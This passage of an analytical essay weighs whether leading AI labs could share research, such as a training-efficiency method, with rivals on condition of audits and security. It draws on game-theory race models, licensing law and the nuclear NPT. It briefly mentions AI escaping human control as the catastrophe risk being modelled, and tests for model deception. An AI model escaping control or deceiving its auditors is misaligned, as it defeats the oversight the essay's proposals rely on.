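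The difference matters because contract law mainly offers compensation, and the harm from a missed safety duty is hard to measure in money. The parties in *Jacobsen* admitted that there might be no way to calculate damages for the breach. Lab A would have the same trouble calculating its loss if Lab B turned away an auditor. A copyright claim makes it easier to get an injunction, a court order to stop, and can also bring legal fees and damages set by statute, as the law firm Brooks Pierce explains in *Federal Circuit Says "Open Source" Licenses Are Enforceable Under Copyright Law*. So Lab A should write that Lab B may run the code "provided that" it admits the auditor, rather than grant permission in one clause and ask for audits in another.

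Good wording may not be enough. When *Jacobsen* returned to the trial court in 2009, the judge still refused a preliminary injunction because Jacobsen had not shown that irreparable harm was likely. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), another appeals court held that breaking a condition infringes copyright only if the condition is connected to the owner's exclusive rights, such as copying. A duty to admit auditors might fail that test. Lab A could strengthen the connection by licensing each training run separately, so that Lab B was allowed to copy the code for a new run only while it held a current audit certificate. Lab A would have to put similar limits on the method itself in a trade secret licence, a type of licence the court in *Jacobsen* did not consider.

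### An example with three labs

Suppose Labs A, B and C form a pool for three years. Lab A has found a method that cuts the computing power needed for training by a third, so a $900 million run would cost $600 million. Its rivals would need about eighteen months to find the method themselves. These numbers and the terms below are invented.

Before anyone signs, a neutral engineer tests the method on small models and tells Labs B and C only how much it saves. All three labs, including Lab A, then accept four conditions:

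- An auditor tests every major model before release and again every six months, and gets a version without safeguards.
- No lab releases a model that answers 1 in 20 or more of the auditor's secret questions about biological weapons.
- Each lab protects its model weights and the shared research at RAND's level 3, and outside specialists try to break in once a year.
- Each lab tells the others about a serious safety incident within three days.

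Lab A keeps the method to itself for the first six months so that it can profit from the discovery. It then gives a written description to each lab that has passed the security test. In month nine, it gives the working code and the settings for large runs to each lab that has also passed its first full audit. Labs B and C therefore get the code nine months before they would probably have found the method themselves. Labs B and C would have had almost no reason to sign if Lab A had insisted on a delay of eighteen months.

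The same six-month delay applies to later discoveries. Twice a year, every member hands over what it knew about training efficiency six months earlier, except for results that the auditor considers too dangerous to share.

The saving could pay for a good deal of safety work. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring added a computing overhead of about 20%. If Lab B's commitments raised the cost of its $600 million training run by the same percentage, the run would cost $720 million, still $180 million less than without the method or the commitments.

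A member can leave with six months' notice, but it receives no more research from the day it gives notice. When it leaves, it must delete the shared code, but its researchers will remember how the method works. The audit and release conditions continue to cover any model it trains with the method for another two years, or until the method becomes public. Without this term, Lab B could collect the code in month nine, give notice in month ten and be free of audits by month sixteen.

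If Lab A leaves, Labs B and C keep the code as long as they meet the conditions. Without this rule, Lab A could threaten to leave and withdraw the code whenever it disliked its own audit results.

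## When would a leading lab offer to share, and a follower accept?

The invented pool assumes that Lab A wants to offer its method, and that Labs B and C would rather accept the conditions than continue alone. Stafford and Trager's 2022 working paper models when both would be true. They marked it as preliminary, and some of its results come from numerical calculations rather than proofs. The model is mainly useful for showing what each side gives up.

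### The rules of the model

Two states, a leader and a follower, build up knowledge of AI one unit at a time. In each period, each side decides whether to do research, which costs 1. Research produces a new unit of knowledge with probability ν and causes an accident with probability φ. Each side loses λ in an accident, whoever caused it, so each side's research imposes an expected loss of λφ on its rival as well as itself.

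Each period, a side earns α from each unit of knowledge that it alone holds and α/2 from each unit that both sides hold. For example, if the leader has seven units and the follower has five of them, the follower earns α/2 on each of its five. The leader earns the same on those five, plus α on each of the other two.

At the end of each period, the leader can share some of its extra knowledge with the follower. This knowledge carries no accident risk for the follower, because the leader has already tried it.

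Both sides are trying to reach transformative AI, a discovery that would completely change their strategic position. Nobody knows how far away it is. Each discovery new to both sides has probability θ of being transformative AI. The side that gets there first then receives τ in every later period, and the other side loses κ. Both sides value a payoff in the next period at a fraction δ of the same payoff now.

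### The bargain and the grim trigger

Without a deal, both sides do research until one wins or falls so far behind that it gives up. Under the deal, the follower does no research, and each time the leader makes a discovery, it shares one older discovery with the follower. If the leader has seven discoveries and makes an eighth, a follower with five receives the sixth, and the gap stays at two. The leader doesn't have to share anything after the decisive discovery.

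The follower gets a growing stock of knowledge without paying for research, but gives up its chance of winning. The leader is certain to win. Both suffer fewer accidents because only one side does research.

A grim trigger enforces the bargain, so a single breach ends cooperation for good. If the leader makes an ordinary discovery and shares none of it, or if the follower does any research, both return to racing. The threat is credible because neither side would gain by holding back alone once the race had restarted.

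However, a permanent race would also hurt the lab that had kept the agreement. Both labs would then have good reason to negotiate a new one, and a lab that expected this would have less to fear from breaking the first. A grim trigger is useful for testing whether any threat could sustain an agreement, but real labs would probably want a milder penalty.

### A worked example

In one of the paper's examples, research succeeds 40% of the time (ν = 0.4), and a discovery at the frontier has a 10% chance of being the decisive one (θ = 0.1). Each side's research causes its rival an expected loss of 0.25 a period from accidents (λφ = 0.25). The winner gains 1 a period (τ = 1), the loser loses 4 (κ = 4), and δ is 0.95.

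A unit of knowledge is worth 0.9 a period to a sole holder (α = 0.9). Sharing it permanently halves the leader's income from that unit, to 0.45 a period. With later periods discounted, the total loss is 9, equal to the cost of nine periods of research.

Stafford and Trager plot the result. Solving their model with the same numbers gives the values below, in units of one period's research cost. A side with a positive gain prefers the bargain to a race.

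| Gap in units | Follower's chance of winning a race | Follower's gain from the bargain | Leader's gain from sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | −4.1 | +3.3 |
| 2 | 24% | +2.2 | +0.8 |
| 3 | 17% | +5.8 | −0.5 |

At a gap of 1, the follower refuses. It has a 35% chance of winning a race, and winning instead of losing is worth 5 per period forever. The shared knowledge isn't worth enough to make it give up that chance. The leader would gladly share, since it could easily lose the race.

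At a gap of 2, both labs accept. The follower's chance of winning has fallen to 24%, and pursuing that chance would mean funding years of research and suffering losses from accidents. If the leader refused to share its latest discovery, the gap would widen to 3, but the follower would still win 17% of the time. Avoiding that risk and the follower's accidents is worth 0.8 more to the leader than the 9 it loses by sharing. This margin is less than the cost of one period's research, so a small change in the numbers could make the leader refuse.

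At a gap of 3, the leader refuses to share. If it kept its discovery, it would move four units ahead, and the follower would then win only about 12% of races. The follower would accept a bargain, but it now poses too little threat for the leader to offer one.

A second example reduces the harm of losing from 4 to 1 and leaves everything else the same. Because losing is now less bad, the follower would accept a deal at any gap, but the leader would refuse to share at any gap. Higher stakes can therefore make a deal possible, since the leader may then have enough to lose that sharing is worthwhile.

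### How the gap changes the deal

Stafford and Trager use the term "Hopeless Laggard effect" for the idea that a race is easiest to avoid when one side is far ahead. They find that the effect holds only if ordinary discoveries are not too valuable. The first example shows where the limits are when only α, the value of a unit of knowledge, changes.

If α is below about 0.33, a follower that is far enough behind stops doing research without being offered anything, because the knowledge it could expect to find would not make up for what it would lose on research and its own accidents. If α is between 0.33 and 0.5, a distant follower would keep going, but the leader is willing to share knowledge in return for its stopping. Sharing a unit lowers the leader's payoff by less than the 0.25 a period it could expect to lose from the follower's accidents.

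Above 0.5, a leader loses more by sharing than from accidents. If it is far ahead, it prefers to keep its discoveries and put up with a race it will almost certainly win. It will share only if the follower is close enough to be dangerous, but a follower that is too close won't agree to stop racing. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. It occurs when discoveries are frequent, each one is unlikely to be decisive, and the stakes of winning are high. If ordinary discoveries are valuable enough, there is no gap between the labs at which both will agree.

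*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about the gap. It models a moratorium, in which both sides pause and neither shares anything. The further ahead the leader is, the more willing it is to pause if the follower does too, because its chance of winning is already high and racing adds little to it. The follower becomes less willing to pause as it falls behind, since racing can multiply its small chance of winning.

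In Stafford and Trager's model, the leader is therefore reluctant because the deal requires it to share its research. A lab with a long lead may be quite willing to slow down but still unwilling to give its rivals a training method.

### When one side cannot see what the other is doing

The basic model assumes that both sides can see everything. In one extension, the follower can do research in secret while still receiving the leader's older discoveries. The follower earns nothing from its secret knowledge until it reveals it, and an accident would expose the secret research.

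For some parameter values, the follower would gain by cheating, and the leader never agrees to share because it expects this. For other values, the follower stays honest even though nobody can inspect it, particularly when transformative AI is probably many periods away or accidents are likely or would be very harmful. The follower would then lose a good deal by doing secret research and have only a small chance of winning.

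Another extension instead hides the leader's discoveries from the follower. The follower can't demand a unit after each discovery, so the leader hands one over on a fixed schedule. This can also work, but bad luck can end the deal. Suppose research succeeds 40% of the time and the leader owes a unit every three periods. The leader has a 22% chance of finding nothing in any three periods. If that happens often enough, the gap closes and the leader has nothing left to give. The follower can't tell this from cheating, so the race restarts even though neither side cheated.

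Stafford and Trager also argue that a little cheating might help, because the chance to do some research on the side could draw in a follower that would otherwise refuse. Large-scale cheating would require hiring and equipment that a rival would probably notice. This reasoning is reasonable for a ban on research but less reassuring for a safety commitment, since a lab could quietly weaken a safeguard without hiring anyone.

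### Why knowledge can work where cash fails

The leader could instead pay the follower to stay out of the race. A single large payment would be a poor incentive, because the follower could take the money and keep racing. Regular payments solve that problem but have another.

Suppose a follower would give up racing once it was five units behind. While it takes the money and does no research, the leader keeps making discoveries and the gap grows. At a gap of five, the leader can stop paying, since the follower is no longer a threat. The follower expects this, so at a gap of four it starts racing while it still has a chance. The leader expects that too, and so has less reason to pay at a gap of three. The arrangement can collapse this way before the first payment.

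Sharing knowledge avoids this by keeping the gap between leader and follower constant. The follower is as dangerous in the tenth year as in the first, so the leader has the same reason to keep the agreement. Stafford and Trager find that sharing knowledge can work where paying cash fails when ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is still far off.

Paying the follower cash sometimes works when sharing knowledge doesn't. If discoveries are rare, the payments may last long enough for the follower to accept them. The growing gap between the labs also makes the agreement more likely to survive surprises, because a follower that falls further behind is less likely to be tempted back into the race.

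The case against cash is weaker for AI labs than for states. Stafford and Trager accept that a single payment could work if an authority enforced the contract, and two companies in the same country can at least go to court. Offering access to a model, as in Project Glasswing, would have the same weakness as cash, because the follower would probably fall further behind and the leader could eventually withdraw access without much fear.

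### Sharing profits instead

The windfall clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, is another way to make losing less bad for a lab. AI developers would promise in advance to give a large part of any extremely large profits to good causes. The winning lab would keep less, and the losing labs would still see part of the profits go to something they value.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds this promise to an earlier model of an AI race. Each firm chooses a level of safety, which is its chance of avoiding a disaster if it wins. More safety slows the firm down. A firm that is well ahead can be careful, but one that is narrowly ahead has to give up some safety to keep its lead, especially if it strongly dislikes the prospect of its rival winning.

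Suppose the leading firm has an advantage of 0.2, on a scale where complete safety would reduce that advantage by 1, and regards a rival's victory as 80% as bad as a disaster. In the version where firms know one another's abilities, it chooses a safety level of 0.2 divided by 0.8, or 25%, which leaves a 75% chance of disaster. Now suppose every firm has pledged 90% of the prize to causes that they all value at 60 cents on the dollar. Losing is then much less bad, and the leader can choose complete safety. Its expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.64, and the loser's from 0.05 to 0.56.

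These numbers are very favourable because the model assumes that firms can eliminate the risk and that they care a good deal about the causes. But Bova and colleagues find that firms benefit from joining in a wide range of cases, and benefit most when the race is most dangerous. In their version, the pledge takes effect only if every competitor has signed, so no firm has to worry about binding itself while its rivals stay free.

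The one large advantage of a windfall clause over sharing research is that it doesn't make anybody's models more capable. Its main weakness is that the winner doesn't have to pay until it has won, when the other firms have nothing left to withhold. By then, the winner might also be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it. Under conditional sharing, the leader shares research during the race, so a follower that stops receiving it can respond before the race is over.

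The clause also contains no safety commitment. It only gives firms less reason to cut corners, so a firm that misjudged the danger could still be careless. A pool could combine profit sharing with safety commitments by offering members research now and a share of any extreme profits later in return for audits.

### If the players are companies

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that care only about profit and never share research. The firms choose how fast to improve their models while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. If the better model gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits.

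A grim trigger can restrain these firms too. Unless the risk is very high, both can keep to the safe pace indefinitely if, and only if, each earns more that way than in a race. When the risk to the firms themselves is low, they race no matter what threats they make. Sharing research would probably be most useful in that case, because a lab that doesn't fear a disaster needs some other reason to be careful.

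The threat also gets weaker if firms can hide their progress. Suppose safety advances at half the maximum speed of development, and labs keep new models private for six months. A firm that secretly went at full speed would gain a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival found out. Fudenberg and Koh find that, at intermediate levels of risk, cooperation fails if this delay exceeds a certain length. They suggest that evaluators such as METR could shorten the delay by working inside the labs.

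So the basic logic of threatening to race again applies to companies as well as states, provided each company notices a breach reasonably soon.

### If the follower stays in the race

Labs B and C are easier to persuade than the model's follower because they would only have to build advanced AI more carefully and admit auditors. The follower one unit behind refused because it would have had to give up a 35% chance of winning, which is a much greater loss than admitting auditors.

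But the leader becomes harder to persuade. If the follower in the worked example kept doing research but adopted safeguards that prevented all its accidents, the leader would save 0.25 a period until the race ended, worth at most 2.8 in total. It would lose 9 by sharing one unit, and sharing would also bring the follower closer to winning. The leader gained from the original bargain only because the follower left the race.

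The loss of 9 is too high for many real discoveries because it assumes that the leader gives up its advantage forever. The invented pool gave Labs B and C Lab A's method nine months before they would have found it themselves. If each period is a month, losing 0.45 a period for nine months amounts to a loss of about 3.3 for Lab A. That is not far above 2.8, although it still leaves out the greater chance of being overtaken.

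A leader might therefore need something else in return, such as a licence fee or the followers' own research. The model includes only accident losses to the two players, so a leader that also cared about harm to people outside the industry would have more reason to share. A leader that cares only about its own profit would probably offer older discoveries, which give it little remaining advantage, and keep its newest ones.

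The followers in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) are more like Labs B and C. They decide whether to deploy a technology before learning how to minimize its risks. When the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the follower isn't very capable, the follower uses the risky technology only if it catches up. This is a reason to keep the gap roughly constant, as the original bargain does, even when the follower is allowed to continue its research.

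Safety commitments can also make a deal last longer. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries while both keep buying computing power. The longer the pause lasts, the faster a country that cheats can catch up, so the agreement becomes harder to sustain. In Gan's example, cooperation remains possible for 18.9 months. Matching safety research that both countries can verify extends this to 25.5 months by making cooperation worth more and cheating less attractive. Neither country advances during Gan's pause, so the benefit could be smaller for labs that are still competing.

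### Whether labs could measure the gap

In the example, the deal works only when the gap is exactly two units. Other values allow a wider range, and a more realistic model might not have such sharp boundaries. Real labs would still have trouble knowing whether they were inside the range, because a lab's best model may be one its rivals have never seen. A small error could matter if American labs are as close together as Amodei thinks.

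The number of months between two labs can also be a poor guide to the threat the follower poses. Gan describes a hypothetical follower that is six months behind and initially gets 81% of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader stopped, this follower would need 12 months to catch up, because it would have less and less left to learn from. A second hypothetical follower, also six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader, would need only 4.4 months. Lab A therefore has more reason to make an offer to a rival that could catch up by itself than to one that mostly copies.

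If Lab B already learns a lot from Lab A's papers, products and former employees, it will also accept fewer conditions in exchange for the rest of Lab A's research.

Better information might not make the race safer. Bova and colleagues build on a model that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published in 2016, and note that firms in that model could take more risks when they knew more about their positions. Stafford and Trager reply that this result assumes the firms know exactly what they must do to win. Since nobody yet knows what transformative AI will require, they expect information to help more, by letting each side respond to a breach. Their argument is persuasive while the route is unclear, but it would become less so if the labs agreed on what remained to be done.

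### More than two labs

The model has only two players. With a third, sharing would reduce risk less, because Lab C may still win even if Lab A persuades Lab B to drop out. Lab C would also benefit from Lab B's restraint without having promised anything. Sharing would cost Lab A more, too. If three labs divided the value of a discovery equally, Lab A's income from it would fall from 0.9 a period to 0.3.

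Bova and colleagues use a rule under which nobody is bound until everybody has signed. This rule would help with this problem, but it would also give every lab a veto. Lab A could instead set a minimum number of members, or make an offer only to the labs it fears most.

A grim trigger is also cruder with more than two labs. If Lab B turns away its auditor, ending the whole pool would punish Lab C for something it didn't do. Cutting off only Lab B is fairer and easier to carry out, but it is a weaker threat because the other labs would not return to an unrestricted race.

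The exact gaps in the worked example are therefore a poor guide to real labs. The case for sharing a series of discoveries is much more likely to apply to them, as is the point that a leader has little reason to keep sharing with a follower that no longer threatens it.

The timing result probably also holds. Stafford and Trager's bargain works best when each discovery is unlikely to decide the race, because both sides can then expect many more exchanges. If labs believed the next major discovery would be decisive, the leader would have a strong reason to keep it, and the follower could expect little research from later exchanges. Lab A would find it easier to form a pool while its rivals still thought the decisive discovery was several years away.

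## Would sharing lower the risk of a catastrophe or raise it?

A deal that suits Labs A, B and C could still leave everyone else in more danger. If Lab A shares its training method, its rivals catch up, and a closer race may make all three labs less careful. But sharing also makes a head start worth less, which gives each lab less reason to hurry. Which effect is stronger varies between models, mostly because their assumptions differ about how much the labs share and whether anything holds the labs to their safety commitments.

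### Why a close race can be more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team chooses between safety and speed, and a disaster leaves every team with nothing. Bova and colleagues later adapted this model for the windfall clause, keeping the same choice.

In the earlier example, the leading lab had an advantage of 0.2, regarded a rival's victory as 80% as bad as a disaster, and chose a safety level of only 25% because its rival could also cut corners. If the leader had chosen 50%, the follower could have won with a safety level just under 30%, for an expected payoff of almost 0.3. Letting the leader win would have given the follower only 0.1, a 50% chance of a result worth 0.2. If the leader chooses 25%, the follower gets 0.05 either way and has no reason to overtake. The leader's safety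 level is therefore its lead divided by how much its rival dislikes losing.

Sharing shrinks that lead. If Lab A's method halved the lead to 0.1, the leader's safety level would fall to 12.5%. If it eliminated the lead, neither lab would take any precautions. In this model, sharing without reliable verification is therefore worse than not sharing. But if the two labs were level and auditors held both to a binding safety level of 90%, the chance of disaster would be 10%, compared with 75% before they shared anything.

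Sharing might also make labs dislike losing less, for instance because the loser would keep receiving the winner's discoveries. If it halved that dislike, it would cancel out the effect of halving the gap.

The abstract of *Racing to the precipice* adds that extra teams can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. One reason is that when there are many teams, the best two are likely to be close in ability. If teams' abilities are spread randomly over a range of 0.6, and they know one another's abilities and dislike losing as much as before, the average chance of disaster is 75% with two teams and 87.5% with five. The exact percentages mean little, because they depend on an arbitrary scale for how much safety slows a team down. But the concern about small gaps between teams applies to any deal that helps followers catch up without controlling what they do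 next.

### If every lab published its findings at once

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) is much more favourable to sharing. The paper covers the period between an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. It considers three labs that each divide their computing power among customers, safety research and capability research. Total computing power doubles every six months.

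The danger rises as models become more capable and falls as safety knowledge accumulates. A year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the danger at every later stage by about 64%. If labs go slower, they therefore reach each stage with more safety knowledge, but they also spend longer with models that are already dangerous.

A catastrophe at any of the three labs destroys all three businesses, but each lab counts only the loss of its own when deciding how fast to go. Each also wants a commercial prize worth half the industry's eventual value. Arriving a year before two evenly matched rivals raises a lab's chance of winning that prize from a third to 55%.

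| Case | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No reward for arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all three labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| One rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

These figures describe a scenario and are not estimates of the real risk. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on capability research. The other rows follow from these choices.

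Labs following the common rule move more slowly because they wait another month whenever doing so reduces the accumulated danger by more than 0.25%, the loss from waiting. A racing lab waits only if the reduction is at least 8.3%. It counts only a third of the danger it adds, which triples the threshold from 0.25% to 0.75%, and it requires about 7.5 percentage points more to make up for a worse chance at the prize.

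If racing carried a 25% chance of catastrophe instead, the common rule would lower it to 3.8%. If the chance from racing is below about 12%, labs in Gan's model never race at the assumed speed, however much they value arriving early. Few companies would nearly stop capability research for years, as in the last row of the table, and a rule that allowed only a year's delay would still leave a 47% risk.

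Gan then considers labs that publish every capability finding immediately. All three work from the same knowledge and finish together, so each has a one-third chance of the prize however much research it does. Each lab's expected payoff is

e^(−H(z)) × e^(−rT(z)) × (B + Π/3)

where z is the labs' average research effort, H is the accumulated danger, T is the time they take, r is the cost of waiting, B is the value of one lab's business and Π is the prize. The first term is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe, and the second reduces the value of a later arrival. A lab can change only z. The three labs' combined payoff is exactly three times this expression, so the z that is best for one lab is also best for all of them. Gan's Proposition 3 concludes that they would choose the same slow pace as under the common rule, without anyone imposing it.

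The labs slow down because their research no longer gives them an advantage. This improves safety in the model, but it would delay any benefits from more capable AI. Gan lists three ways real releases fall short of this ideal: a delay gives the publishing lab a head start, labs can keep some research private, and foreign rivals can use what the labs publish. The model covers only the danger of AI escaping human control, so it leaves out criminals or terrorists who might use published methods.

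### If the labs share only some of their research, and later

The hypothetical pool keeps new discoveries private for six months, covers only training efficiency and is open only to members. Each term makes a deal easier to accept but moves it further from Gan's ideal.

The six-month delay before sharing may be the biggest problem. If Lab A is two months ahead, Lab B will probably find the same method before Lab A has to share it, and sharing would then do nothing to slow the race. If American labs are as close together as Amodei thinks, sharing would affect only unusual discoveries, such as the first method in the invented pool. In Gan's contest, a lab that arrives six months before two rivals who are level with each other still wins 44% of the time, so a six-month head start is worth pursuing.

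Partial sharing could still help if it made arriving first less valuable. When Gan halves the contest's sensitivity to a head start, the labs spend 8% of their computing power on capability research and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 49%. That calculation doesn't include any extra speed from the shared research.

Gan's model can give a rough idea of that extra speed. A method that cuts the computing power needed by a third lets 50% of a lab's computing power do the work of 75%. If all three racing labs had it from the start and spent as much as before, they would finish in about 16 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe would rise from 75% to about 79%. In this scenario, the harm from one shared method is much smaller than the benefit of a weaker contest. But the harm from a series of methods would add up, and the contest might not weaken at all.

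The extra speed from sharing is less of a problem when labs share everything, because they would do less research until they were back at the pace they preferred. Labs that share only some of their research still want to win, and they would probably use the work this saved them to go faster.

A pool might also make the race more dangerous by keeping in it a struggling lab that would otherwise have given up. Gan finds a 53% chance of catastrophe with two racing labs, 75% with three and 81% with four, although these figures assume that an extra lab adds no danger if everyone keeps the same pace.

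One member slowing down alone wouldn't achieve much either. If only one of Gan's three labs adopts the common rule's pace, the other two reduce their research share only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, compared with 6% if all three slow down. Developers outside a pool could weaken it in the same way.

### If the follower catches up

Stafford and colleagues' preliminary model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* has more mixed results. Each side can deploy the most capable technology it can build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. A side that waits may learn how to do more, or how to do the same thing more safely.

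Helping a patient follower catch up can increase the risk, because it may then stop waiting. But a follower that strongly dislikes losing may already be gambling on technology it barely understands, and catching up would let it get the same performance from a safer version. Catching up therefore reduces the risk when such a follower's current technology has a decent chance of winning. If its dislike of losing is weak enough or its chance of winning is low enough, catching up increases the risk or leaves it unchanged.

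AI labs probably resemble the patient follower more often. Losing a market harms a company, but much less than a catastrophe that kills its staff and customers. A lab close to bankruptcy, or one convinced that its rival would misuse the technology, might be more desperate. Participants who fell behind in the race experiment took more risks, which is a reason not to dismiss the possibility of a desperate lab.

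A third player complicates the advice further. Stafford and colleagues find that, at intermediate levels of hostility and capability, two leaders and one follower can be safer than a single leader or a three-way tie. In that case, Lab A might reduce the risk by sharing with Lab B but not Lab C.

Fudenberg and Koh give another reason to let a follower catch up. In one equilibrium of their model, a leader near the limit of what is safe slows down or pauses until its rival catches up, and then both keep to the safe pace. Sharing research could shorten that wait. But a leader that is already far beyond the safe limit would keep racing, because it would give up too much by waiting for safety research to catch up.

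### When safer technology leads to more risk

Safety research can also lead labs to take more risks because deploying models has become safer, an effect called risk compensation. For example, suppose a lab plans to deploy one model with a 10% chance of causing a serious accident, and better safeguards halve that to 5%. If the lab responds by deploying two such models, the chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, almost the same as without the safeguards. If it deploys three, the chance rises to 14.3%, which is higher than without them.

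Stafford and colleagues show how this could happen in a race. In one example, the rivals are not very hostile, and a weaker, better-understood version of the technology has a 5% chance of causing a disaster each time someone deploys it. If the most capable version has a 21% chance, both sides can hold back while one is ahead, and they use the weaker version if they draw level. With these numbers, the chance that the race ends in disaster is about 4% in their model.

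Now suppose researchers reduce the danger of the most capable version from 21% to 16%. Both sides then deploy it at every stage, and the overall chance of disaster rises to about 17%. Even if researchers reduced the danger of that version to 5%, the overall chance would be slightly higher than when its danger was 21%, because both sides would deploy it at every stage.

This sharp reversal comes partly from giving the players only a few choices and assuming they settle on the safest pattern of behaviour available. It is also less likely between bitter rivals, because they may already be using their most dangerous technology, in which case making it safer reduces the risk. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes hold back a small safety improvement until further work has made the technology much safer.

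Gan finds a weaker form of risk compensation. If safety research became 25% more productive and the labs kept the same pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But the labs would speed up, so it would fall only to 66%. Requiring them to use 25% of their computing power for safety, instead of 5%, would also make them race harder, but the chance would still fall to 54%. Adding a common rule on speed to that requirement would lower it to 4.1%. So Lab A's audits could be worthwhile even if they did nothing to slow its rivals, but they would achieve much more if combined with a limit on speed.

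Fudenberg and Koh reach the opposite conclusion about how labs would respond. In their model, faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain because labs can safely develop faster and so gain less by racing. If safety advances at half the maximum speed of development, a lab can double its pace by racing. If safety advances at 90% of that speed, racing makes the lab only 11% faster. Faster safety research would discourage racing only if labs knew the safe pace and cared about staying within it. Otherwise, they seem likely to respond to safety advances by taking somewhat more risk.

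A sharing agreement could limit releases by requiring an auditor to test each major model first. Lab B then couldn't respond to better safeguards by rushing out three times as many models. But three models that each pass a test with a 5% accident risk still carry a combined risk of 14.3%, so the labs may want their auditor to consider the total risk from all their models.

### Whether labs should know where their rivals stand

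Members of a pool would learn a lot about one another's progress, which can be dangerous, according to *Racing to the precipice*. A lab that knows little about its rivals has to choose a safety level that suits a range of possible gaps. If it learns that a rival is right behind, it may abandon most of its precautions. In the example above, a lab that learned its lead was 0.02 and not 0.2 would cut its safety level from 25% to 2.5%.

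Emery-Xu and colleagues find that states compete less when they discover their capabilities are far apart, but drastically reduce safety to win when they discover they are close. On balance, they find it safer for everyone's capabilities to be public than for each state to know only its own, unless a small lead is very likely to decide the race.

That exception may be important for labs that expect the next discovery to be decisive. The pool could then limit what auditors reveal. An auditor could tell Lab A that Lab B had passed its safety and security tests without saying how capable Lab B's unreleased model was. Such reports would be enough to enforce most of the invented pool's conditions, but not a limit on how fast members develop new models. To enforce that limit, the auditor would have to measure Lab B's progress, but it would need to report only whether Lab B had exceeded the limit.

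### Whether to withhold safety research as a threat

Lab A could also withhold safety research from labs that refuse audits, but this would leave those labs' models more dangerous. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* instead proposes that labs collaborate on safety research to avoid a race to the bottom.

Suppose Lab C's next model has a 10% chance of causing a serious accident. Lab A's method for detecting deception would reduce that to 6%, or to 3% if combined with audits. If Lab A withholds the method until Lab C accepts audits, the risk is 3% if Lab C accepts and 10% if it refuses. Compared with giving the method away, this lowers the expected risk only if Lab C accepts at least 57% of the time, which is a lot to expect from such a weak threat.

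Lab A can avoid this problem by giving the detection method away and withholding only its training method. If Lab C then refuses the deal, its risk stays at 6%. If it accepts, its risk falls to 3%, plus any risk added by faster development. The deal is still worth making if the training method adds less than three percentage points of risk. If it adds more, Lab A should withhold the method even if Lab C is willing to accept the audits.

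Safety research and capabilities research are hard to separate completely. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) opposes racing but discusses the argument that alignment research depends on progress in capabilities, because researchers need powerful models to study and may eventually use them to do the research. If this argument is right, withholding capability advances from Lab C could also slow its safety work. Lab A could reduce the delay by letting Lab C's safety researchers use Lab A's best model without showing them how it was trained.

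Simulations also weakly support cooperation on safety research. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games in which people played governments and AI companies. The companies usually raced, and often emphasised safety to governments while neglecting it internally. Deception was common even after the players had agreed to slow down. The three facilitators came to think that coordination on safety research could be critical, but they based this on games they had run themselves, not on evidence of how real companies behave.

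Because of the risk of compensation, Lab A shouldn't automatically publish every safety result. A technique that makes a dangerous model look just safe enough to release could do harm, especially if Lab C has refused any limits on deployment. Giving away a reliable test for deception is easier to justify, because Lab C may learn from it that its model isn't safe enough.

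## What happened when nuclear technology was shared on conditions?

Since the 1950s, governments have exchanged civilian nuclear technology for promises about weapons. These exchanges are probably the longest test of conditional sharing between parties that distrust one another. The main agreement is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to get any and could expect help with nuclear power in return. Stafford and Trager based their model on this bargain.

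Sharing nuclear technology is risky because power stations and bombs need much of the same technology. Most power reactors run on uranium in which 3% to 5% of the atoms split easily, while a bomb typically needs about 90%. Enrichment plants raise that share, and a country that can reach 5% can usually learn to reach 90%. Reactors also produce plutonium, which can be used in a bomb once a reprocessing plant separates it from the used fuel.

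### The terms of the treaty

Under Article II, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to make or otherwise acquire them. The five countries that had tested a weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep theirs, although Article VI commits them to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The duties are therefore much less equal than in the invented pool, where Lab A accepts the same audits as its followers.

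Article III of the treaty requires each country without nuclear weapons to let the IAEA check all the nuclear material in its civilian programme. Inspectors compare the country's records with their own measurements, and leave seals and cameras in place between visits. Under the official text, UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, a country that joins late must start negotiating its inspection agreement by the day it joins and bring it into force within eighteen months.

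Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises an "inalienable right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and promises members the fullest possible exchange of equipment and information. Nuclear Policy 101 (2021) criticises the negotiators for largely failing to define how this right applies to fuels that can also be used in explosives. A country can build an enrichment plant, admit inspectors and come close to making a bomb without clearly breaking the treaty. An AI agreement would have a similar gap if it protected "research" without defining which models that covered.

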